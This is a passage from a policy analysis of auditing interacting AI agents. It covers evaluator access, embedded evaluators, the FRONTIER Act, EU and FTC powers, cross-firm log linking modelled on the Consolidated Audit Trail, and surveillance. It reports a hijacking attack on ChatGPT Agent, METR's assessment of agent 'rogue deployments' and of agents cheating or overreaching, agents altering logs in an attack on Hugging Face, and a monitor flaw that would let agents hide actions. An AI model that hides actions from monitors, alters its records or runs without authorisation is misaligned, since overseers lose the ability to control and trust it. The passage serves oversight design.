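A tester with only the public product could pose as the wholesaler, answer an order with "accepted" and see whether the buying agent orders again. Tests of a released product can also find serious faults. In July 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, attacked ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses websites on a customer's behalf. CAISI had received early access, which helped it understand how the system worked. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two security flaws that the testers found and at first thought useless to an attacker. When the testers combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent, the attack worked about half the time. It could let an attacker control the computer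 the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*.

The UK's AI Security Institute had deeper access for its tests of biological misuse. OpenAI gave it versions of models with some protections removed and let it see their intermediate reasoning, TMCnet reports. Similar access would let testers check whether one agent can persuade another to exceed its spending limit when no filter intervenes.

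Only logs show what deployed agents do. They may also include an agent's written reasoning, which in the café chain's case might show that the agent took "accepted" to mean the order had failed. Auditors should treat such reasoning only as a clue. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) warns that a model's explanation of its own decision can be plausible without being true.

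Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, which determine its behaviour. An auditor who has them can run many copies of the model in private and examine its internal workings. If two retailers' pricing agents both learned to keep prices high, the auditor would want to know whether the agents run on the same model and what its training rewarded. Auditors can use documents and interviews to learn what staff did. For example, OpenAI's on-call staff advised before the attack on Hugging Face that testing could continue, which an auditor could not have learned by examining the models.

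### Testing several firms' agents together

An auditor with complete access to the café chain might still be unable to fully explain even the chain's own agent. Reed and colleagues point out that a single agent may depend on several companies. One company trains the model, others adapt it, and another uses it. Each knows about risks that the others do not, and may not disclose them for commercial reasons. Some risks appear only when the parts are combined. The café chain's night of orders could therefore involve three firms that run agents, the suppliers of their software and one or two model developers.

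A joint test would put the three agents in a closed copy of the marketplace, with no real money or coffee, and let them trade. But each firm would have to supply its logs and its agent exactly as it runs in practice. Any firm could refuse, and those with the most to hide may be the most likely to do so. If a test needs five firms and each independently has an 80% chance of agreeing, all five will agree only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

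The number of possible tests also grows quickly with the number of firms. Twenty firms form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, so nobody could test every combination. An oversight body would have to choose which to test, probably starting with agents that often trade together or have already drawn complaints.

Voluntary cooperation has provided some audit access. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, with some safeguards relaxed. Only the two companies had to agree, and the tests did not cover interactions between one company's deployed agents and the other's.

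Financial regulators can require firms to take part in joint tests. Under a 2014 SEC rule, US stock exchanges and clearing houses must test their backup systems together at least once a year and require selected member firms to take part. An AI law could impose a similar duty on firms whose agents trade with others, or a marketplace could include it in its membership terms. The oversight body would need to run the tests itself and keep each firm's logs from the others. Otherwise, competitors could use a test meant to detect price coordination to learn how to coordinate their prices.

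### What METR learned inside four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is the closest thing so far to an audit of several AI companies at once. METR is the non-profit evaluator that later investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. The companies also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally and how fast it was improving.

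METR examined whether the companies' own agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but lacked the means to make one that could withstand strong countermeasures. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* counts 44 incidents in METR's report, including cases where agents cheated or overreached.

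Outsiders could not have learned much of this from public products, because the agents were working inside the companies. METR published the report in May 2026 and expected the danger to grow within months. The attack on Hugging Face happened in July, during an OpenAI test. METR's access had allowed it to give a useful warning about this kind of event, but gave it no power to make any company act on the warning.

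The terms also limited what the public could learn. A company could leave at any point before it approved the release of its information, and METR would then not have disclosed that it had taken part. Companies could remove or anonymise their own non-public information, and METR mentioned these changes only where it thought the omission mattered a great deal to its conclusions. Companies could not veto the final report, but METR acknowledges that its need for good relations influenced its decisions. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to the assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

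METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but any evaluator that needs an invitation to return will face the same pressure. The assessment was also designed to examine agents inside each company, not interactions between different companies' agents.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive called on every leading AI company to give a team of outside evaluators continuing, "employee-like" access (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine the training process as well as finished models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

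Later that month, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company agreed to have an outside auditor or evaluator assess its safety controls. The accord does not specify a common auditor or a standard testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

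Anthropic has given six employees of METR, an outside evaluator, company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly challenge without revealing what was redacted. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR had started work on these terms by 15 October. Other evaluators have weaker terms. For example, SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing Anthropic's assessment of biological and chemical weapons risks, needs approval before it can publish.

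Even METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. The lack of customer data matters most for incidents that arise from interactions between agents, because that data presumably includes the records of agents that customers run. METR can study how Anthropic trains its models and uses them internally, but it probably cannot trace the orders that a customer's buying agent places.

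OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The assessors can examine some of the resources that OpenAI's own researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The blogger Zvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months. They will look for signs that models might secretly work against their developers. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but it can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

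Critics think this falls well short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee approaches Apollo without prior approval, Apollo must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An engineer who had seen agents communicating when they should not might therefore hesitate to raise it. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

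Amodei cites banking as a precedent, since government supervisors work inside some large banks. But those supervisors are public officials, and a bank cannot send them away or decide which records they may request. Even so, they can still miss information they need. In 2012 JPMorgan lost about $6 billion through a trading office in London. The US national bank regulator had dozens of examiners at the bank, but JPMorgan had left the office's results out of some regular reports, and the examiners had not noticed or objected. An embedded team needs a list of the records it should receive and someone responsible for asking about any that are missing.

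*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) includes embedded evaluators among its five principles for legislation. A legal duty to grant access would help because companies can refuse or withdraw voluntary access. Two months earlier, Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute for testing, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

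### Audits under the FRONTIER Act

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would make much of this access compulsory. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the bill in July 2026, and Congress has not passed it. Its duties increase with the size of the developer:

- A large developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. It would have to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it follows its own published safety framework.
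- A very large developer has passed $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. It would also need continuing assessment by a verification organisation licensed by the Department of Commerce, with a report at least every six months.

In both cases the outsiders could demand timely, unredacted access to the records, staff and systems they reasonably need. A developer that refused could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The verification organisation would send each report to the department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften it first. The report would also have to describe any significant limit on what the assessors could see. Under such a rule, METR's readers would have learned more about what the four companies withheld.

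The bill would do less for multi-agent systems. It places audit duties on developers of the most capable models, but not on deployers or marketplaces. The continuing assessments concern catastrophic risk, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Harm from coffee orders will never reach that threshold, and even a long-running price increase across a whole market might not count as a single incident.

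Each verification organisation would report on one developer at a time, but the Department of Commerce could request the unredacted reports and supporting material for every very large developer. It could then compare them to see, for example, whether agents from two companies had tried to escape their monitors in the same way. The audit provisions would permit this comparison but not require it.

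Anthropic has drafted an alternative bill, which leaked in October. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi describes it as a variation on the FRONTIER Act, stronger in some respects and weaker in others.

### Powers under European law

Since August 2026 the European Commission has had compulsory powers to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. It can demand documents from a developer. If these are not enough, or if it suspects a serious risk across the EU, it can test the model and ask for access to the source code. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

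A scientific panel of independent experts advises the Commission. The panel can issue a formal alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. It can also ask the Commission to request information from a developer, but it cannot compel access itself. The Commission might still find an alert from outside experts hard to ignore, especially if the panel could make it public.

These powers concern individual models, but interaction incidents often depend on how deployers set up their agents. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) find that most agents count as AI systems under the EU AI Act but not necessarily as high-risk systems, and most of the Act's duties apply to high-risk systems. Enforcement is also split between the Commission's AI Office and national market surveillance authorities, which check products once they are on the market. Gardhouse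 and colleagues argue that agents blur this division and that occasional checks are a poor way to oversee agents.

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act takes a different approach, which better suits incidents that arise from interactions between agents. It gives researchers access to data from very large online platforms (those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU), such as Amazon's marketplace. If agents from a hundred companies trade there, Amazon holds records of all their dealings, so a researcher needs access to only one company's data.

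Researchers who want non-public data apply to a national regulator. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can protect the data and make their results publicly available free of charge. If the regulator approves, it sends the request to the platform. The platform can ask for changes only if it does not have the data or if access would seriously endanger security or confidential information, and it must then suggest an alternative.

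The research must concern systemic risks, such as harm to consumer protection, so a study of pricing agents that collude might qualify. But a platform's records contain offers and orders, not the agents' reasoning, and smaller marketplaces are exempt. Platforms may also resist giving access. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

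### The Federal Trade Commission's subpoenas

In the United States, the FTC can already compel several AI companies to produce evidence. In October 2026, it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, CBS News reported (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). It reportedly sought documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

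The FTC can thus get the deepest level of access, to documents and staff, without a company's consent. But it looks for unfair or deceptive practices, and a company that fears a penalty will answer through its lawyers and volunteer little. Engineers are more likely to discuss a puzzling exchange between agents with an auditor who cannot punish them. Subpoenas are therefore useful to an oversight body as a last resort but poorly suited to monthly checks.

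### Trade secrets, privacy and security

AI companies worry that evaluators will carry their secrets to competitors. The details of how a company trains a model may be its most valuable property, but evaluators may also need them to judge the risk. One remedy is for evaluators to inspect the material on the company's premises. Between 21 July and 11 August 2026, two safety non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to OpenAI to study its system for monitoring agents. OpenAI escorted them and lent them devices that stayed in the building, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

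The researchers still found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitor, so tight security on site did not prevent a worthwhile audit. The restrictions on publication were a bigger problem, because OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact that summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose the redactions. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses in its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

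A better approach to redaction is to let an outsider check it. When Anthropic prepared a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it let METR compare the public and unredacted versions. METR (2025) judged that the redactions were justified on balance. The FRONTIER Act would go further for the reports on very large developers. A state attorney general who receives the reports and thinks a redaction is too broad could ask the Department of Commerce to review it, and the department would have to do so within 30 days of the request. This seems the best arrangement for a public body, because neither the company nor its evaluator makes the final decision.

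Vetting the oversight body's staff can reduce the remaining risk. Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company they examine. An oversight body could also run background checks and temporarily bar former staff from joining competitors of the companies they examined, although this would make recruiting harder.

User privacy is a separate problem because a company cannot simply waive it on its customers' behalf. Agents' logs may contain home addresses, medical details and confidential negotiations. Most checks for harmful interactions could begin without the text of messages. The time, the parties, the type of action and the amount would have been enough to reveal the café chain's loop. The auditor would have needed the text only to explain the loop, and could have requested just the few exchanges that looked suspicious.

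Collecting even these details in one place would create a target for thieves. In 2015 the US government's personnel office disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on more than 21 million people. An AI oversight body would face the same kind of attackers, and perhaps also AI agents trying to find out how it detects them. The body could instead leave most records with the companies and send auditors to search them there. But a company could alter its logs before the auditors arrived, and the auditors might never know unless they could compare the logs with another firm's copy of the same exchange.

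## Identifying agents and keeping linked records

To check one firm's log against another's, an auditor must find the entries in each that describe the same interaction. US regulators could not do this reliably after the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. They needed nearly five months to reconstruct what had happened. They then ordered the creation of the Consolidated Audit Trail, which is the closest precedent for tracking AI agents from one company to another.

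### Reconstructing the Flash Crash

Worries about Greek government debt had already unsettled the markets that day. At 2:32 p.m. Waddell & Reed, an investment firm in Kansas, started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures that track the S&P 500 share index. The program aimed to sell the equivalent of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time", according to the regulators' final report, quoted in Mother Jones (2010). Other traders' programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them. This raised the volume, so the selling program sped up.

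Chilton, then a member of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, valued the contracts at more than $4 billion in *Crash Cart* (2010). He described how traders who exploit price differences spread the disruption to other markets within minutes. Share indices fell about 5% in five minutes. More than 300 shares and funds lost over 60% of their value, and some that had cost $30 or more sold for a penny, according to the SEC's *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2012).

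Twelve days later, investigators had noticed the large seller but did not know whether the fall in futures had caused the fall in shares or the reverse. The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) noted that trading took place in microseconds, but collecting data about it was neither standardised nor fully automated.

The CFTC had a second-by-second account of the futures market by early July. All E-mini trading took place on one exchange, which had a complete list of the offers to buy and sell. Shares traded on dozens of venues, so the SEC had a much harder job. Its staff obtained lists of offers from four exchanges, more than 5.3 billion records in all, and tried to fill the gaps from other sources. They could not reliably remove duplicate orders or put events from different sources in sequence. Their final reconstruction, which covered an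 estimated 90% of the day's activity, showed that buyers had disappeared from the futures market first.

No single record existed because each exchange and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory organisation, kept separate records in different formats. These records generally identified the broker but not the customer. Regulators could ask brokers for customers' names, but the replies covered only completed trades and gave the date without the time. One customer might also appear under different names at different brokers. In FINRA's records, one broker might report sending an order that another never reported receiving, and neither had to correct the mismatch. About 0.5% of a day's events stayed unmatched in the winter of 2011–12, and the share was more than twice that over a longer period.

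A marketplace operator that hosts every agent in a transaction is in much the same position as the futures exchange and may be able to reconstruct an incident alone. When agents meet on the open internet, their records are scattered, as share traders' records were in 2010, but there is no common regulator to collect them.

### How the Consolidated Audit Trail works

The SEC proposed the audit trail less than three weeks after the crash and in 2012 adopted a rule requiring it. It approved the joint plan from the exchanges and FINRA in 2016, but the system was not fully running until July 2024. Exchanges and brokers report when they receive, send on, change, cancel or carry out an order. Each report identifies the firm and gives the time and terms of the order. A customer identifier lets regulators follow the same customer across different brokers.

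The SEC first wanted every order to keep one number throughout its life, but it settled for a method that the plan calls a daisy chain. Suppose broker A records a customer's order as A17 and sends it to broker B with the reference R5. Broker A reports both numbers. Broker B reports that it received R5 from A and recorded the order as B92. A central computer matches the two mentions of R5, joins the records and gives the chain a single number. The brokers can keep their own numbering as long as both report the hand-off.

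Brokers' clocks may be up to 50 milliseconds off the official time kept by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), while exchanges' clocks must be within 100 microseconds. The SEC dropped its original demand for real-time reports after firms objected to the cost, and firms must now report by 8 a.m. on the next trading day. Corrected and linked records reach regulators six days after the trade, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026). Regulators can use these records for investigations, but they arrive far too late to help stop a crash.

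In 2016 the SEC expected the system to take in about 14.6 trillion records a year, at an annual cost of $55.8 million. In 2024 it took in 154 trillion, and the first budget for 2025 exceeded $248 million. One cause of the growth in data was the number of price quotes for options, which rose from about 8.8 billion on a typical day in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025. Cheaper storage and simpler processing helped cut the 2026 budget to about $156 million. The SEC has also allowed the operators to delete options market makers' quotes after six months and everything else after three years.

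Privacy objections also changed the design. The original plan would have put Social Security numbers, dates of birth and account numbers in the central database. The SEC dropped that requirement in 2020, and by January 2026 it no longer required names or addresses either. Regulators can still see that one customer traded through five brokers, but they must ask a broker for the customer's name.

The system's legal position is less settled. Plaintiffs in a Texas class action dispute the SEC's authority to require the system. A federal appeals court struck down the system's funding arrangement in July 2025, and opponents challenged the replacement within days of its approval in March 2026. Under the replacement, brokers pay two thirds of the fees but have no vote on the committee that runs the system. In *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, SIFMA, a trade association whose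 members include these brokers, urges the SEC to run the system and pay for it from its own budget.

In August 2026 the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, said the agency would rescind the 2012 rule, change the audit trail's funding and consider whether it had the resources to take over, according to *US SEC's Consolidated Audit Trail faces overhaul, Atkins says* (Roland, 2026). Accounting Today's *SEC weighs direct funding of Consolidated Audit Trail* reports that changes are unlikely before late 2027. For now, the trail remains the only source that lets regulators follow individual orders across markets. It covers shares and options but not futures, so anyone reconstructing another Flash Crash would also need records from the futures market, where the first one began.

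### What to record about agents

Most parts of the audit trail have an equivalent for AI agents. Some already exist inside companies, but few work reliably between them.

| In US share trading | Equivalent for agents | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Customer and firm identifiers | An agent identifier that leads to an answerable organisation | Firms label their own agents; a universal identifier is only a proposal |
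| A customer's instructions to a broker | A record of who delegated the task and with what limits | Some payment protocols use signed authorisations |
| Order events | Messages, tool calls, commitments, changes and cancellations | Many firms log these, in different formats |
| References that link firms' reports | A transaction reference that both sides record | Protocols can carry one; a general duty to keep it is only a proposal |
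| Three years of storage | A minimum period for keeping logs | EU rules for high-risk systems will require six months |
| Records that brokers cannot secretly rewrite | Storage that agents cannot write to | The technology exists, but its use is mostly voluntary |

An agent identifier links an agent's actions to that agent and to the organisation answerable for it. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving one to each running instance of an AI system. Two instances of the same model may have different instructions, tools and spending limits, so the model's name reveals little about what either might do. Others could use an instance's identifier to look up facts about it, such as past incidents.

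*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) adds a way to bind an agent's actions to a legally recognised person or company. The paper compares such shared systems to HTTPS, which secures connections to websites. Finance already has a suitable code for organisations, the 20-character Legal Entity Identifier, which regulators introduced after the 2008 financial crisis. An agent's identifier could start with this code, followed by numbers for the agent, its software version and the run.

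If a deployer runs a thousand agents, identifying only the deployer would repeat a weakness of the old trading records. The SEC found that when regulators could see only a broker's combined orders, one customer's manipulation might be hidden among other customers' trades, and harmless orders from several customers might look suspicious together.

The delegation record should show who gave an agent its task, what it was allowed to do and when that authority changed. In the earlier example, a company lowered its buying agent's limit during a negotiation. If the log contained only the final purchase, the agent would appear to have ignored its limit. The delegation record would show an investigator that the agent last checked the limit before the change.

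Both sides of an interaction should log it. Some trading firms want the SEC to drop part of its two-sided reporting as duplication, and the SEC has asked for comments on the idea. For agents, the second report seems worth the extra work, because a difference between the two reports may be the cause of the incident, as it was in the café chain's night of repeat orders.

Logs should include tool calls, which are an agent's requests to other software, because an agent can empty a database or move money without messaging another agent. The software that carries out the tool call should write the log entry, so the record does not depend on what the agent reports.

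The EU AI Act will require providers and deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months. Gardhouse and colleagues note that these duties will start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Six months would be too short for some interaction incidents. German petrol stations' margins began to rise only about a year after competing stations had adopted pricing software, so an investigator with six months of logs would have had none from before the software was adopted to use for comparison. The audit trail's three-year retention period seems more suitable for the basic facts of each transaction, while firms could delete most message texts sooner.

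The Hugging Face case involved altered records, so agents should not be able to edit or delete their logs. Each entry can also be given a hash, a short code calculated from its contents and the previous entry's hash. Changing an old entry then changes every later hash. A person or agent with full control of the log could recalculate them all, so the firm should regularly send the latest hash to an outsider. Checking the log against that hash reveals later changes, but not entries that were false from the start or left out.

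### Standards in use and under development

Ordinary software already has much of the technology needed to link records. Trace Context, a web standard published in 2020, defines a reference that programs can pass along with a request, so that engineers can follow the request through dozens of services. Companies mainly use it to find faults in their own systems. They often discard references that arrive from outside, and they keep many of the resulting records for only days or weeks.

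The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in 2024, links agents to tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), announced in 2025, links agents to one another. Tomašev and colleagues consider such protocols essential to a network of specialised agents, but warn that accountability is hard to trace when many parties contribute to an outcome.

An agent that uses A2A can publish a "card" describing its skills and how to contact it. The card can name the organisation behind the agent, and its publisher can sign it so that others can detect changes. A2A also gives each task a number, which the two sides can use to match their records. But A2A is a communication standard, so it does not check whether the organisation on the card is a real company or require anyone to keep the task numbers for investigators.

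Payment companies have the strongest reason to establish who authorised an agent, because someone must bear the loss from a disputed purchase. Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol, also announced in 2025, a customer signs a digital mandate that states what an agent may buy. The merchant can check the signature, and both parties can keep the mandate as evidence. The mandate is close to the delegation record described above, but it covers only purchases.

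In February 2026, NIST's cybersecurity centre published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, asking for comments on how organisations should identify agents, control what they can access and log what they do. The paper proposed a demonstration project using existing standards, mainly for agents inside organisations. The project would be useful groundwork, but for interaction incidents between companies, agents need an identifier that outside parties can verify.

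An oversight body should choose a common format before it starts collecting records. The audit trail accepts data in several formats, and the SEC reports that converting them takes computing power and makes the data harder to interpret. The SEC is now asking whether firms should use an existing industry messaging standard. Agent protocols are still new enough that an oversight body can avoid this conversion by asking their designers to add the fields it needs.

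### Following a purchase through four agents

Suppose the café chain's stock agent asks its buying agent for 40 kilograms of coffee beans. The buying agent orders "40 units" from the wholesaler, whose selling agent takes a unit to mean a 60-kilogram sack. The payment company's agent pays the invoice because it is within the $20,000 limit. The café chain has now bought 2,400 kilograms of coffee for $19,200 instead of 40 kilograms for $320.

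If both sides record a reference at every hand-off, an investigator can join the three firms' logs:

| Time | Agent and firm | Action | Reference received | Reference passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00.000 | Stock agent, café chain | Requests 40 kg of beans | None | D-7 |
| 10:00:02.100 | Buying agent, café chain | Orders "40 units" | D-7 | M-31 |
| 10:00:02.160 | Selling agent, wholesaler | Sells 2,400 kg and issues an invoice for $19,200 | M-31 | I-52 |
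| 10:00:03.470 | Payment agent, payment company | Pays $19,200 | I-52 | P-12 |

The references lead from D-7 to M-31 to I-52, and the quantity is first wrong at M-31. The investigator knows that the problem lies between the buying agent and the selling agent, so she can ask those two firms for the text of one message and doesn't need to read anything else the agents wrote that morning.

If the wholesaler's entry lacked M-31, perhaps because its software replaced the buyer's reference with its own order number, the link between the second and third rows would be lost. The café chain's records would end with an order for 40 units, and the wholesaler's would begin with a sale of 2,400 kilograms that matches no request. The invoice names the café chain, but the chain's buying agent might have placed a dozen orders with the wholesaler that morning, so the name alone might not identify the right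 one.

The misunderstanding changed both the quantity and the price, so an investigator who matched the orders by those details might well pick the wrong one. Mismatches between agents often distort the details needed to pair their records. A reference avoids this problem because it does not depend on what either agent understood.

If M-31 survived but the wholesaler had not recorded which agent handled the order, the investigator could still follow the sequence of events. But they would not know which of the wholesaler's agents to test, or whether the others made the same assumption about sacks.

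### When clocks disagree

The reference proves that the café chain's order came before the wholesaler's sale, because the wholesaler could not have received M-31 before the café chain sent it. The logged times alone do not prove this. The café chain logged its order 60 milliseconds before the wholesaler logged the sale, but under the audit trail's rule for brokers, each clock could be 50 milliseconds fast or slow, so the two could differ by up to 100 milliseconds. *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (Lamport, 1978) showed how to use messages to order events without accurate clocks.

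References cannot help when agents react to one another without exchanging messages. Suppose two retailers' pricing agents raise their prices at 10:00:02.160 and 10:00:02.165, according to their own logs. If the two clocks can differ by up to 50 milliseconds, an investigator into possible collusion cannot tell from these times which agent moved first. The second retailer's clock might be 50 milliseconds ahead, in which case its agent acted 45 milliseconds before the other. The order is certain only when the recorded gap is larger than the greatest possible difference between the clocks.

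If two agents posted their prices on the same marketplace, its clock could show which posted first. Otherwise, the log should include each clock's possible error so that investigators can tell when the order is uncertain. Agents built on language models usually take a second or more to choose an action, so a clock error of up to 50 milliseconds will often be acceptable. Fast pricing and trading programs need tighter limits.

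### Copies, private agents and personal data

A company can start thousands of copies of an agent and shut them down within minutes. OpenAI did this on a large scale in the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face. Each copy needs its own run number, along with the number of the agent or person that started it. Otherwise an investigator could not tell whether one copy misbehaved 700 times or 700 copies misbehaved once each. The records must outlast the copies, as trading records survive long after a customer's order has ended.

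Copying an agent can also duplicate the secret key it uses to prove its identity, and an impostor could then act under a legitimate company's name. Firms can limit the damage by giving each run its own key that expires within minutes or hours. They would also need a way to cancel stolen keys quickly and warn other firms that might still accept them.

Agents that people run privately are harder to identify. Anyone with suitable hardware can download an open-weight model, whose weights are public, and build an agent that carries no identifier or a false one. The model's developer may never know the agent exists.

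Other firms could still make anonymity inconvenient. A marketplace might let unidentified agents browse but require an identifier to place an order. A bank might demand stronger proof for a large payment than for a small one. Even so, anonymous agents could send messages, plant instructions or attack websites, and investigators would have to trace them through the accounts that paid for their servers and internet connections. Agents that use an ordinary web browser may also pass for human customers, so websites cannot enforce such rules perfectly.

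Identifiers create a privacy problem when an agent works for an individual. If the agent used the same identifier everywhere, firms could compare records and discover what the person had bought, read and asked about. The audit trail's current approach offers a partial remedy. The company that provides the agent could issue the identifier, and only that company would know the customer's name. It could give the agent a different identifier for each marketplace and reveal the connection only in response to a lawful request.

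This protection would make investigations harder, because investigators would need the provider's help to discover that several codes belonged to the same customer, and a foreign provider might refuse. It would also be incomplete, because a delivery address or an unusual set of purchases can identify someone without a name.

### Central collection or records on demand

Before the audit trail, US regulators mostly relied on records that brokers held and produced on request. They still get customers' names this way. This is cheaper, and a single theft cannot expose every firm's data. But replies may take days or weeks, and the SEC noted that reconstructing one day's trading in one stock could require hundreds of requests.

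Collecting logs takes even longer when an investigator discovers the firms one at a time. Suppose an incident involves five companies, and each takes two weeks to reply. If the investigator can identify each company only from the previous one's records, collecting all the logs takes ten weeks. With a central list of the five companies, the investigator could send every request on the first day and have all the logs in two weeks.

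Collecting everything centrally would be even faster, but the audit trail's costs suggest it could be expensive. The audit trail's records are short and highly structured, yet the SEC underestimated how many there would be by a factor of ten. A record of a hand-off between agents might take a few hundred bytes, while the messages and reasoning behind it could easily take a hundred times as much. Agents may also compare thousands of offers for every purchase, much as options traders issue many quotes that never lead to a trade.

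The best arrangement for now is probably a central index, with the full logs kept by the companies. For each exchange between companies, both sides would send the index the time, their agents' identifiers, the shared reference, the type of action and a hash of the message. They would not need to send the message itself or the agents' reasoning. An oversight body could use the index to find the companies involved and then request the relevant texts from them.

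Even an index would show who does business with whom, and competitors would pay for that information. The body would have to restrict searches, log its own staff's use of the index and delete entries on a fixed schedule. Before collection begins, it should also settle who pays and who has a vote, since the audit trail's operators are still in court over its fees two years after they finished building it.

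Agents from different companies still deal with one another too rarely to justify an index of the whole economy. Marketplaces could start by indexing their own transactions in a common format, so that an oversight body could join the indexes later. Elsewhere, a duty to keep references and produce logs on request would be enough at first. When the café chain and the wholesaler produced their copies of M-31, the investigator could compare each copy with the hash its owner had filed on the morning of the order, before either company knew anything had gone wrong.

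## Detecting harmful patterns across companies

A monitor has to find a harmful pattern among millions of ordinary transactions, preferably before it does damage. Unlike the investigator who compared the two copies of M-31, the monitor doesn't already know which order went wrong. The most developed method for this is trading surveillance, the monitoring of orders and trades in financial markets for manipulation and disorder. In the United States, FINRA does much of this work.

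### From market data to a referral

FINRA first combines the records of many trading venues. *Remarks From MarketsMedia/Traders Magazine Equity Market Structure Town Hall Forum* (Gira, 2016) put its coverage at 99% of the market in listed shares and 65% in listed options. Gira, who then led FINRA's market regulation department, called the result "one virtual market". FINRA has since moved its surveillance to the more detailed data of the Consolidated Audit Trail.

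Software then searches the combined data for known patterns. A traditional pattern is a list of conditions, for example that a customer places several sell orders at different prices, makes a purchase, and promptly cancels the sell orders. When events meet the conditions, the software raises an alert that lists the share, the times, the number of orders and the best prices before and after.

Fixed conditions work poorly when markets are volatile or manipulators change their methods. In FINRA's *Deep Learning* (2022), two of its managers explained that by January 2022 it had replaced 11 of these patterns with eight deep-learning models, which learn from examples instead of following written rules. FINRA had too few examples of some kinds of manipulation and had to find or construct more. The models are also harder to check. A programmer can compare a rule with the code that applies it, but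 a trained model contains no such rule, so staff have to keep testing its results. People still review everything the models flag and decide when to retrain them.

Analysts then look for innocent explanations and close the weak alerts. Brokers must also do this for their own customers, and some do it badly. FINRA fined one firm $1 million after staff closed most of its nearly 150,000 alerts without investigation, often in bulk on the same day, according to FindKnowDo's *FINRA Fines Firm for Trade Surveillance Failures*.

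Alerts that are not dismissed become investigations. FINRA can discipline its own members and refers other suspects to the SEC, other regulators or the police. Gira said that a final resolution could come several years after an alert.

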